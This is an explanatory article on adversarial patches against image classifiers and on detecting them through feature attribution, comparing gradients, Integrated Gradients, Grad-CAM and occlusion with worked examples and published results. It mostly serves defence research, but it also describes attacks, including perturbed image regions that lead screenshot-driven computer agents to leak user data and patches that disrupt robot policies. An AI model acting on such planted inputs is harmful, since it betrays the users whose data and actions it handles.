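# Detecting adversarial patches by their reliance on a few input features

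## What are adversarial patches, LaVAN noise and feature attribution?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". The label with the highest score is the prediction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the prediction wrong. One way to create one is with an adversarial patch, a confined, visible region of the image, often printable as a sticker, whose pixels the attacker has optimised until the network outputs a wrong label.

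One idea for detecting patches is to check which pixels the prediction depends on. If a small square in the corner of a photograph causes a wrong label, a method that scores each pixel by its contribution to the label should assign much of the total to that square, and blanking the highest-scoring pixels should change the label. How well this works depends a good deal on how the attacker made the patch and how the defender computes the scores.

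The patch itself has a simple formula. Let x be the original image, written as a long list of numbers between 0 and 1. Let m be a mask of the same length, with 1 at every position inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and let d hold the pixel values of the patch. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Take a strip of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and a mask that is 1 only at the last position, where the patch has the value 0.9. The result is 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9. Three pixels come through untouched and the old value of the fourth has vanished.

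Most earlier attacks added faint noise to the whole picture, x′ = x + δ, and kept the magnitude of every entry of δ below a limit ε so small that a person sees no change. A patch instead changes only a few pixels, but by as much as the attacker likes. A network trained to withstand small changes everywhere may therefore still fail against a large change in one place. Patches also suit physically realisable attacks, in which the attacker puts an object or a print in the scene without touching the digital image.

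### A patch that survives printing

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a single patch that would work in any scene. They trained it on many images at once. At each step the procedure draws a random photograph, a random position, and a random scaling and rotation, pastes the patch in accordingly, and measures the probability that the network gives to the target label. It then shifts the patch's pixels along the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises that probability fastest. Written out, the patch they look for is

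p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target label, A is the operation that pastes patch p into image x at location l after transformation t, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. The averaging is what matters here. A pattern that works only on one background, or only in one exact spot, has a poor average, and the optimisation moves away from it. A printed sticker in front of a camera also turns up at unpredictable sizes and angles, so a patch that already tolerates such changes has a fair chance of surviving the trip through printer and lens.

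Brown and colleagues used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They optimised one patch on all five together and others on a single network. These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the network's internals. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which did far worse than the optimised patches. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), Brown and colleagues' patch has to cover about 10% of the image in the white-box setting to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, and a disguised patch about 35%.

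In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. That was a white-box attack. When Brown and colleagues tried the patch on a third-party phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They also advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

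### LaVAN: smaller, and off the object

Karmon and colleagues say they were interested in the blind spots of classifiers and were not attempting a physical attack. Their standard set-up for LaVAN (Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise) puts a square of 42 × 42 pixels on an image of 299 × 299, covering just under 2% of it, and feeds the result to the network Inception v3. For noise tailored to one image, they chose positions near the corners, where the patch was least likely to cover the main object. This restriction matters because glasses with an adversarial frame, or stickers across a stop sign, hide some of the features that a classifier needs, whereas LaVAN noise changes the label while leaving the object whole.

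The objective has two sides. Write M(y | x′) for the network's raw score for label y, before the final step (softmax) that turns raw scores into probabilities. The attack looks for the patch values d that maximise

M(target | x′) − M(source | x′)

where the source is the label that the network currently gives. One term pushes the target up and the other pushes the current label down. The algorithm computes both gradients, updates the patch with their difference, pastes it back in and checks whether the target has reached the required probability, which Karmon and colleagues set at 90%. For noise tailored to one image they stopped after 10,000 steps at the latest.

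LaVAN noise can take two kinds of values. In the "image domain", the algorithm clips the patch to the valid range from 0 to 1 after every step, so the result can be saved or displayed as a picture. In the "network domain", the values may go outside that range. Ordinary image files can't store such a patch and printers can't print it, so an attacker would have to feed the values directly into the network.

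Patches also differ in how widely they work. Single-image noise is made for one photograph, one target label and one position. Moving it by a single pixel makes the classifier return to the original label with high confidence. To make transferable noise, Karmon and colleagues sampled a new image (from a set of 100) and a new position at every optimization step, much as Brown and colleagues had done. They made these patches for 14 target labels and tested them in the lower right corner of 100 unseen images.

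| LaVAN noise | Target label with at least 90% confidence | Target label comes first | Original label lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, unrestricted values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Transferable, unrestricted values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Transferable, valid pixel values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the last row applies to real image files, and its results are the weakest. The paper gives the number of configurations behind the first row as 100 in one place and 110 in another. The scores behind the averages also differ widely between labels. With valid pixel values, the "baseball" patch got an average target score of 0.98 on pictures of bananas, while the "volcano" patch got only 0.06. On pictures of academic gowns, the baseball patch averaged 0.18, and none of the other thirteen patches got above 0.02.

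LaVAN's patch is smaller than Brown and colleagues' (2% against 10%) in large part because Karmon and colleagues dropped the requirement that the patch work when rotated, scaled or printed, so the difference is not a fivefold improvement. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, also separates the two, describing Brown and colleagues' patch as one that an attacker can print and attach to objects, and LaVAN as an attack in the digital domain. It describes both as white-box. Karmon and colleagues also report that the network's gradients mostly did not highlight the patch, which is a problem for finding patches by attribution.

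### Patches against current systems

Both papers attacked classifiers that are now old, while newer work attacks systems that act. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) attack robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They optimised a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, shown as a 25 cm square lying under an object in the scene, using the internals of only one policy. They then used it unchanged against four others in simulation. One of these, π0, completed 93% of its tasks without a patch and about 24% with it. A square of random colours in the same place reduced this to 76%, so about 17 points of the loss come from having any such square there and the other 52 from the optimisation. The patch's position also matters, since π0 still completed between 50% and 77% of its tasks with the same patch elsewhere on the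 table. Liu and colleagues report that printed copies disrupted a real robot as well, but they give the figures only in a supplement.

An attacker doesn't need to print a patch if the target model reads a screen. *MIP against Agent* (2025) studies attacks on agents that operate a computer by taking screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The attacker perturbs a region of an image, which can be a desktop wallpaper or part of a social media post. When that region appears in a screenshot, the agent takes harmful actions, such as leaking the user's private data.

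Attacks on commercial products have been much less successful. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the sign recognition systems of four car models. Some of the attacks worked every time against a particular function. But 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and car had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of detection. An attack that succeeded 95% of the time at each of 20 independent moments would hide the sign for the whole approach only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power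 of 20). An attack's success rate against a model on its own therefore may not predict how well it works against a product that uses the model.

### Attribution

Given a network and an input, an attribution method assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output, usually the score of the predicted label. For images, the features are pixels, and plotting the numbers over the image gives a heat map. Attribution methods define contribution differently, and the differences matter for patches.

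The plain gradient is the oldest choice and takes the least compute. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to compute saliency maps, which show the size of the derivative of the label's score with respect to each pixel. This measures how much a small change to the pixel would affect the score, not how much the pixel contributed to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of two investments, x₁ and x₂, whose total value after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If someone put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the first would produce 1,050 of the final sum and the second 500, even though the second has a much larger gradient (10, compared with 1.05).

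Gradients also fail when a network saturates, meaning its output no longer responds to a feature that affected it at smaller values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, the function's only input.

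Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of any evidence (for images, commonly an all-black picture). The method then walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by how far each feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example with b = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is the amount by which the output rose. The two match because Integrated Gradients satisfies a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all features sum to F(x) − F(b). If a black image gets a score near 0 for "toaster" and the patched photograph gets 0.99, the pixel scores add up to about 0.99, and one can measure how much of that total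 lies on 2% of the pixels. Individual scores can be negative, so anyone who reports a share has to say how they treated the signs. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

Integrated Gradients gives a pixel that equals its baseline value a score of zero, however much that pixel affects the output, because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a patch therefore score zero. The straight path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among methods that integrate along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that this makes Integrated Gradients a natural member of its family, but objects that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

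Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, computes small grids called activation maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each place in the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to it, adds them up, and sets negative totals to zero. With two maps weighted 0.5 and −0.25, a cell where their values are 4 and 2 gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a cell where their values are 0 and 4 gets −1, which becomes 0. For VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 × 14 grid for the whole image. A LaVAN-sized patch would span about four cells, so Grad-CAM can show roughly where a patch is but not which of its pixels matter.

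Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The score for a region is F(x) minus F of the image with that region blanked, so a large drop in output means the region mattered. This measurement is direct but slow, and the scores need not add up to the total change in output when everything is blanked. Take F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with 0 as the blank value. Blanking either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Occlusion scores also depend on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues show an image on which the occlusion map focuses on the main subject only when the squares are large.

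### Flagging, recovering, proving

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags as attacked, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. A detector that flags 180 of 200 attacked images and 30 of 1,000 clean ones has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 3%. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every image has a perfect detection rate. The detection rate also depends on whether the evaluation includes failed attacks, such as the roughly 21% of valid-pixel LaVAN images in the table above that kept their original label.

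The least ambitious defences only flag an attack. Something else must then decide how to respond, for instance by refusing the image or calling a person, which is easy enough for a photo app but harder for a moving car. Recovering the right label is more difficult than flagging, because the defence has to return the label that the image would have received without the patch. This is possible in principle with LaVAN noise, which leaves the whole object visible, but it may be impossible when a patch covers the object.

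Claims to meet either aim usually rest on tests against known attacks, which can't rule out an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. A certified defence comes with a proof. Certified detection means that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the label without raising an alarm. A certificate for the label itself is stronger, because it means that no such patch can change the label at all. PatchGuard++, which *CertVLA* (2026) cites in its work on a certified defence for robot models, offers provable detection, and *PatchCleanser* offers certifiably robust classification. A certificate covers only patches up to its stated size, so one for patches that fill 2% of the frame gives no assurance against a sticker that fills 10%.

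## Why does a patch draw attribution to a small region?

When a patch in one corner of a correctly labelled photograph makes a network label it "toaster", the original image x and the patched image x′ differ only inside the patch. The network computes a fixed function of its input, so the whole change in the toaster score, F(x′) − F(x), comes from the patch. This is true of any network and any patch. It also gives researchers a known right answer for judging explanations of a network's decisions, which they rarely have. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, argue on these grounds that a reliable attribution method should highlight the patch, and they use patches to test whether it does.

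### Why some of the score lands outside the patch

A method can highlight the patch without putting the whole score there. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the patched image and a baseline, and the photograph around the patch differs from an all-black baseline too. A model with two inputs shows how the split works. Let p be 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is absent, let b do the same for the background, and let the toaster score be

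F = 6p + 2b + 4pb

The patch alone adds 6 to the score, and the background alone adds 2, perhaps because it includes a kitchen counter. The last term adds 4 only when both are present, which brings the score to 12. At the baseline, where both are 0, the score is 0.

Integrated Gradients moves p and b from 0 to 1 together. At a fraction α of the path, the gradient with respect to p is 6 + 4α, which averages 8 over the path, and the gradient with respect to b is 2 + 4α, which averages 4. The patch therefore gets 8 of the 12 and the background gets 4. But removing the patch lowers the score from 12 to 2, a drop of 10. The two figures for the patch differ because removing it eliminates all 4 units of the joint term, while Integrated Gradients assigns half of them to the background. Occlusion counts the joint term in full for both, which gives the patch 10 and the background 6.

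Using the clean photograph as the baseline would solve the problem. Every pixel outside the patch would equal its baseline value and score zero, so the patch would get the full attribution of 10. This isn't useful for detection, though, because a defender who had the clean photograph could find the patch by comparing the two images.

How much the joint term matters probably depends on the kind of patch. LaVAN noise made for a single image stops working when shifted by one pixel, so its effect must depend on how it fits its surroundings. A universal patch is trained to work on many photographs, so its effect can depend much less on its surroundings. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the change such a patch makes inside the network hardly depends on the photograph underneath.

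### What pushes the influence into one place

We should expect the patch's contribution to be large compared with everything else in the image, mainly because the patch covers so little area. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, the last activation maps form a coarse grid with a feature vector, a long list of numbers, at each position. Just before the network computes its scores, it averages these vectors over the grid, a step called global average pooling. Suppose the grid has 49 positions and each contributes one unit of evidence for "banana" and none for "toaster". A patch that controls four positions leaves 45 units for "banana", so its four positions must supply more than 45 units for "toaster", or more than 11 each. A patch that controlled 24 positions would need barely more than one unit at each.

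Real networks are less strict than this. A patch can lower the old label's score while it raises the new one's, and its influence spreads into neighbouring positions. But Yu and colleagues point out that the pixels with a real effect on a grid position form a bell-shaped area around its centre, much smaller than the area that could affect it in theory. A patch therefore leaves most feature vectors largely unchanged and has to change the average through the few it reaches.

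Yu and colleagues used this argument to estimate that an attack can succeed only if the largest change the patch makes to any feature vector is at least 2.2 times the average length (norm) of the clean image's vectors. In tests on ResNet-50, with LaVAN patches covering 5% of the image at random positions, the ratio exceeded this bound for 99.2% of the images. The derivation is quite idealised, since it assumes that training has aligned both the network and the patch with their labels as closely as possible, so the agreement with experiment is more persuasive than the algebra. A similar ratio, taken at the centre of the patch for the earlier layers, grows through the network, averaging 1.05 after the first group of layers they measured, then 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39.

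Capping the length of feature vectors tests whether long ones contribute to the attack's success or are only a by-product. Yu and colleagues added a step that shortens any vector longer than 1.1 times the average length to that limit. ResNet-50's accuracy on images with LaVAN patches rose from 0.3% to 59.5%, even though the attacker had optimised the patches against the capped network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. Large activations therefore account for much of the patches' effect, but not all of it, because the capped network was still about 14 points less accurate on patched images than on clean ones. With a slightly tighter cap, accuracy was 58.3% for square patches and 55.4% for patches four times as wide as they were tall. This difference is consistent with a stretched patch spreading its influence over more of the grid.

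*PatchGuard* (2020), a defence paper, applies the same reasoning to networks whose grid positions each see only a small part of the image. This sets a strict limit on the number of local features a patch can affect, so an attacker has to create a small region of abnormally high values to change the label.

Large activations lead fairly directly to a bright spot on a Grad-CAM heat map. If a network averages its grid and then applies a single layer of weights, the Grad-CAM value at a position is proportional to what that position adds to the label's raw score, with negative amounts set to zero. In the example with 49 positions, the whole "toaster" map would lie on the four positions that the patch controls. Methods that score single pixels are not tied to the grid this directly.

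The way attackers train universal patches also pushes attribution toward the patch. A universal patch has to work in many scenes, such as a beach, a kitchen or a crowded street, so it must influence the network more than the strongest competing object likely to appear with it. Brown and colleagues connect this with classification tasks in which a photograph may contain several objects but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient one. They believe that their patch exploits this by being "much more salient than objects in the real world". They did not measure salience, but their ordinary picture of a toaster had a much weaker effect than the patch, which lends the idea some support.

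### How to measure concentration

Researchers measure the concentration of a heat map in several ways. All of them start from a map with no negative values, so researchers usually take absolute values or drop the negative scores first. Dividing each score by the total then gives pixel i a share qᵢ, and the shares add up to 1.

The energy ratio is the sum of the shares inside the patch. For an even map, it equals the patch's share of the area, so a ratio of 8% is no evidence of concentration in a patch that covers 8% of the image. The top-k% share is the sum of the shares of the k% of pixels with the highest scores, wherever they are. Entropy, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, is highest for an even map and falls to 0 when one pixel has all the attribution. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between the scores of two randomly drawn pixels, divided by twice the average score. It is 0 for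 an even map and nearly 1 when one pixel has all the attribution. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies it to the absolute values of attribution scores.

The table gives all four for ten-pixel maps in which one pixel is the patch. In the two middle rows, one pixel holds 55% of the total and the other nine hold 5% each.

| Map | Energy ratio | Top 10% share | Entropy (bits) | Gini |
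|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 10% | 3.32 | 0 |
| Peak on the patch | 55% | 55% | 2.42 | 0.45 |
| Peak on another pixel | 5% | 55% | 2.42 | 0.45 |
| Everything on the patch | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

Of the four measures, only the energy ratio depends on where the peak is, and computing it requires knowing where the patch is. This makes it good for research but useless for detecting patches. A detector can compute the other three, but they stay the same if the map's pixels are randomly shuffled, so a map with a few hundred bright pixels scattered over a dog can get the same value as a map with one bright square.

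These measures can also disagree with one another. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares six attribution methods on six networks with ImageNet pictures. The new method it proposes has the lowest entropy on every network, yet only a middling Gini coefficient, while a rival called IDGI has the highest Gini on five of the six. IDGI's maps have a few enormous values, which raise the Gini coefficient, and a flickering background, which raises the entropy. (Part of the disagreement may have another source, because the comparison computes entropy on a greyscale rendering of the scores and the Gini coefficient on a different one.)

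Measured concentration also depends on the resolution of the attribution map. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports entropy and Gini coefficients at several spatial scales for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and for versions of it trained to resist adversarial examples. Coarsening the maps changes the values more for the resistant versions. A concentration figure therefore means little without the map's resolution, and comparing a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM grid with a map that has a score for every pixel can be misleading.

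### How much of the heat map lies in the patch

Subramanya and colleagues report the most extensive figures for ordinary patches, which they compared with patches optimised to stay off the heat map. They put a 64 × 64 pixel patch in a top corner of a 224 × 224 image, where it covers 8.2% of the area and rarely overlaps the main object. For targeted attacks, they chose the target at random from the 999 wrong labels. They then computed the Grad-CAM map for the label the attack produced and calculated the map's energy ratio. In their example, the network mistakes a French bulldog for a soccer ball, and the map for "soccer ball" highlights the corner.

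| Network | Attack | Images | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | Targeted | 50,000 | 76.26% |
| VGG19-BN | Untargeted | 50,000 | 50.87% |
| DenseNet-121 | Targeted | 5,000 | 71.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Targeted | 5,000 | 61.9% |

The 50,000 images are the full ImageNet validation set, and the 5,000 are a random sample from it. If attribution were spread evenly over the image, the patch area would hold 8.2% of it. Targeted patches on VGG19-BN hold about nine times that share, and untargeted ones about six times. A corner without a patch would usually hold less than 8.2%, because corners usually contain little of interest. In a related experiment with the patch at the top left, that corner held 76.96% of the attribution and the top right corner held 1.65%.

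A likely reason for the lower ratio is that an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong label, including one that resembles the right one. If a patch changes the label from "French bulldog" to "Boston terrier", much of the evidence for "Boston terrier" is on the dog itself. This evidence corresponds to the 2b in the worked example, the part of the new label's score that was there before the patch. Failed attacks don't explain the lower ratio, because 99.94% of the images lost their original label.

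These averages include some complete failures. Subramanya and colleagues also attacked GAIN, a version of VGG19 trained with object outlines so that its Grad-CAM maps would fall in the right places. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 labels. Patches tailored to single images had an energy ratio of only 37.9% with Grad-CAM but 80.44% with occlusion. This suggests that the network relied on the patch region, as expected, and that Grad-CAM missed much of that reliance.

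They also trained one universal patch for each of the 20 labels. The energy ratios of these patches average about 70%, which fits the idea that a universal patch relies less on its surroundings than a tailored one, although the two experiments also differ in their choice of target labels. The ratios vary widely: 98.2% for the "tv" patch, 16.9% for "horse", 1.1% for "potted plant" and 0.0% for "bus". Yet the "bus" patch produced its target label on 92.6% of the images and the "potted plant" patch on 98.7%. Nobody had designed these patches to hide. The causal argument applies to them too, so the heat map was wrong about them, and a defender who relied on it would have missed them.

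All of these figures are for patches in the top corners, which is a common limitation. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) criticises testing patches at one fixed position and instead evaluates ten transferable patches at every second pixel position, in three sizes, on all 50,000 validation images. An energy ratio would also be harder to interpret for a patch on top of the main object, because much of a clean image's attribution is already there.

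In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) observe that most of the pixels with high Integrated Gradients attribution lie inside the patch, and they show examples for both Brown and colleagues' patch and LaVAN. They also varied the size of Brown and colleagues' patch from 25% to 40% of the image and found smaller patches somewhat easier to detect, which they explain by the stronger concentration of attribution. This agrees with the argument from area, but even a patch covering 25% of the image is very large.

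### Ordinary images are concentrated too

A concentrated heat map is only suspicious if the heat maps of clean images are more even. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, plot the size of Integrated Gradients scores for ImageNet against their rank. The curve is flat for a long stretch and rises steeply at the end. They conclude that a few features have relatively very high attributions "for any decision", right or wrong. One referee, in the reviews that the NeurIPS conference published in 2019, accepts that attributions are sparse for collections such as MNIST, which has handwritten digits on a black background, but objects that Integrated Gradients maps for ImageNet don't look sparse.

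Later measurements partly support both sides. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) computed Gini coefficients for Integrated Gradients on 1,000 correctly classified images. On ImageNet, the coefficients were 0.71 for VGG16, 0.81 for ResNet-101, 0.60 for DenseNet-121 and 0.63 for MobileNetV3. On a collection of bird photographs, they were between 0.57 and 0.67. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues describe these maps as diffuse and noisy. For comparison, the absolute values of random scores drawn from a bell curve have a Gini coefficient of about 0.41. Clean ImageNet maps are clearly more concentrated than noise, as Jha, Raj and colleagues say, but on some networks not by much, which is probably why they look so messy to the referee.

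Some of the concentration in clean images may also be an artefact of the black baseline. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes better baselines, reports that Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline produces maps about as sparse as those of the best methods it tests. It suggests that this may be partly because the baseline hides important features.

Clean and patched images may overlap on these measures. A map with 76.26% of its total in 8.2% of the area has a Gini coefficient of at least 0.68, the difference between the two shares. It reaches that minimum if the scores are even inside the patch and even outside it. Mehrotra and colleagues report a higher value, 0.81, for clean images on ResNet-101. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for Grad-CAM and the other for Integrated Gradients, and real patched maps will lie above their minimum. Still, a high Gini coefficient alone is not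 enough reason to raise an alarm, because a clean photograph of a small bird against an empty sky should also have a concentrated map.

Recent comparisons of clean and patched images tend to use activations inside the network, which are related to attribution but don't measure how much a feature contributed to the label. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) shows activation maps of a face recognition network in which the patch visibly overshadows the rest of the face, but it doesn't quantify the effect. *SpaNN* (2025) makes a more systematic comparison. It runs clean and attacked images through ResNet-50 and counts the neurons that qualify as important at each of a series of thresholds. As the threshold rises, the counts follow clearly different curves for clean and attacked images. A detector that uses a single threshold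 needs one at which the two curves don't overlap, so *SpaNN* bases its detection on how the counts change across thresholds.

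## Do all attribution methods find the patch?

Two studies of LaVAN noise reached nearly opposite results. Karmon and colleagues used gradients to look for the cause of the wrong label and found that the patch rarely stood out. Jha, Jha and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on LaVAN images for the same network, Inception v3, and found most of the highly attributed pixels inside the patch. The two methods measure different things, so the results probably conflict less than they seem to. Still, a detector's success may depend on which method it uses.

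### The gradient test in the LaVAN paper

In one example, Karmon and colleagues started with a picture of a killer whale that the network labelled "baseball" because of a patch. They changed the whole image in small gradient steps until the label returned to "killer whale", then made a map by adding up the absolute size of the steps at each pixel. If the network were responding mainly to the patch, one might expect most of the change to be there. In another version, they moved the image away from "baseball" without targeting another label.

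In the whale picture, much of the activity was in the patch, but much was also on the whale's body. In a picture of a sports car that the network labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the steps strengthened the front of the car and left the patch almost untouched. Karmon and colleagues call such noise "stealthy".

To find out how common this was, they put each of their 28 transferable patches in the bottom right corner of 100 test images. This gave 1,400 images with unrestricted noise and 1,400 with valid pixel values. On each map, they found the most active 42 × 42 pixel window, the size of the patch, and checked whether it overlapped the patch at all. They measured a window's activity both by its largest value and by the sum of its values.

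| LaVAN noise | Direction of the steps | Overlap, by largest value | Overlap, by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted values | Towards the original label | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unrestricted values | Away from the target label | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixel values | Towards the original label | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixel values | Away from the target label | 0.7% | 5.2% |

Six of the eight rates are well below chance, and the other two are only about twice as high as chance. A 42-pixel window fits into a 299-pixel image at 258 positions in each direction, and 42 of them overlap a patch that sits exactly in the corner, so a window placed at random would overlap the patch with probability (42/258)², or about 2.7%. The rates may be low partly because the activity gathers on the main object, which is usually near the centre. A better comparison would be how often the most active window falls in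 that corner when there is no patch, but Karmon and colleagues don't report this.

Failed attacks can't explain the result. About a quarter of the images with valid-pixel noise did not get the target label, but even if every overlap came from a successful attack, the overlap rate among successful attacks would be only about 7%.

The test has some weaknesses. Steps towards "killer whale" strengthen the evidence for a whale, so they are likely to change pixels on the whale. Steps away from "baseball" address more directly what caused the wrong label, although they gave almost the same results. Adding up absolute values is also a little risky, since a pixel that moves up at one step and down at the next gets a high total despite ending where it started.

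### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input feature, while Integrated Gradients and occlusion are meant to measure how much each feature contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues call the first local attribution and the second global attribution.

A network that has more evidence than it needs shows how far apart they can be. Let p be the strength of the patch, b the strength of the background, and let the score for the wrong label be

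F = min(10, 2p + b)

With p = 8 and b = 1, the sum is 17, so the score is capped at 10. A slight change to either feature leaves the score at 10, so both gradients are zero, even though removing the patch would lower the score to 1.

Integrated Gradients starts from p = 0 and b = 0 and increases both proportionally. At a fraction α of the path, the sum is 17α, which reaches the ceiling at α = 10/17. Before that point, the gradient is 2 for the patch and 1 for the background; after it, both gradients are zero. The patch therefore gets 8 × 2 × 10/17 = 9.41 and the background gets 1 × 1 × 10/17 = 0.59, which add up to 10.

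Saturation of this kind is a plausible explanation for the conflict between the two studies, but the example is slightly too simple. A ceiling on the whole score makes the gradient zero everywhere, while Karmon and colleagues found plenty of gradient outside the patch. To get their result, the ceiling has to apply to the patch's evidence alone, as in

F = min(10, 2p) + b

At the same values, the gradient is 0 for the patch and 1 for the background, so a gradient map would highlight only the background. Integrated Gradients attributes 10 to the patch and 1 to the background. Networks can form such ceilings even when their units have no upper limit. The usual unit, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat.

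Optimising a patch may also reduce the gradient inside it. At a maximum of the attack's objective, no small change to the patch's pixels can raise the objective, so the gradient is zero inside the patch. The pixels outside it aren't optimised, so their gradient need not be zero. Clipping pixel values to the valid range weakens this effect, because a pixel stuck at 0 or 1 can keep a gradient that points out of the range. This would fit the higher sums for valid-pixel noise (5.2% and 5.4%, against 0.13% and 0.15%). The argument is only approximate for transferable patches, because their gradient at the maximum is zero on average over many images, not on each one. Karmon and colleagues also stopped optimising once the target label had reached 90% confidence for 30 steps in a row, which may be well short of a maximum.

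Nobody seems to have tested either explanation directly. Jha, Jha and colleagues did not compute plain gradients for their patched images. They also used a larger patch (50 × 50 pixels) than Karmon and colleagues, and a single target, "baseball", which was one of the most effective targets in the LaVAN paper. They support their observation with example pictures and don't report what share of the attribution lies in the patch, although masking the top pixels usually changes the label, which is further evidence for it. A direct test would compute gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion on the same images, and track the gradient inside the patch along the path from the baseline. If saturation is the explanation, that gradient should be large early on the path and close to zero at the end.

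Jha, Raj and colleagues fed pictures of clothes and letters to a classifier of handwritten digits, and compared how well three attribution methods helped their confidence measure give these pictures low scores. Integrated Gradients did better than plain gradients, and DeepSHAP, a related method that can average over several baselines, did slightly better still. This supports measuring contribution rather than sensitivity, but only indirectly, because the pictures were unfamiliar to the classifier and had no patches.

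*Jujutsu* (2021), a defence against patches, does locate them on a saliency map, but it first averages each value with its neighbours because a box drawn around the highest point can miss the patch. The reasoning is that high values cluster densely on a patch but are more scattered on ordinary objects. Averaging alone can't settle the conflict, because summing the values in a 42 × 42 window does much the same thing, and the patch still rarely came first in the LaVAN test. A survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), describes dense clusters around patches as a common observation but adds that performance depends greatly on the quality of the map, partly because the real object can also be highly active.

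### Choosing a baseline

The scores from Integrated Gradients depend on the choice of baseline. Take a unit that responds to a bright pixel next to a dark one:

F = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

For a white pixel beside a black one, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the output is 1. The output is 0 for a uniformly black, grey or white baseline, so there is always one unit of attribution to distribute.

| Baseline | White pixel | Black pixel |
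|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The unit needs both pixels, but a black baseline attributes the whole output to the white one. One referee of the confidence paper by Jha, Raj and colleagues raised this problem and suggested averaging the scores over several baselines, as DeepSHAP does. Averaging the black and white rows of the table gives each pixel a score of 0.5.

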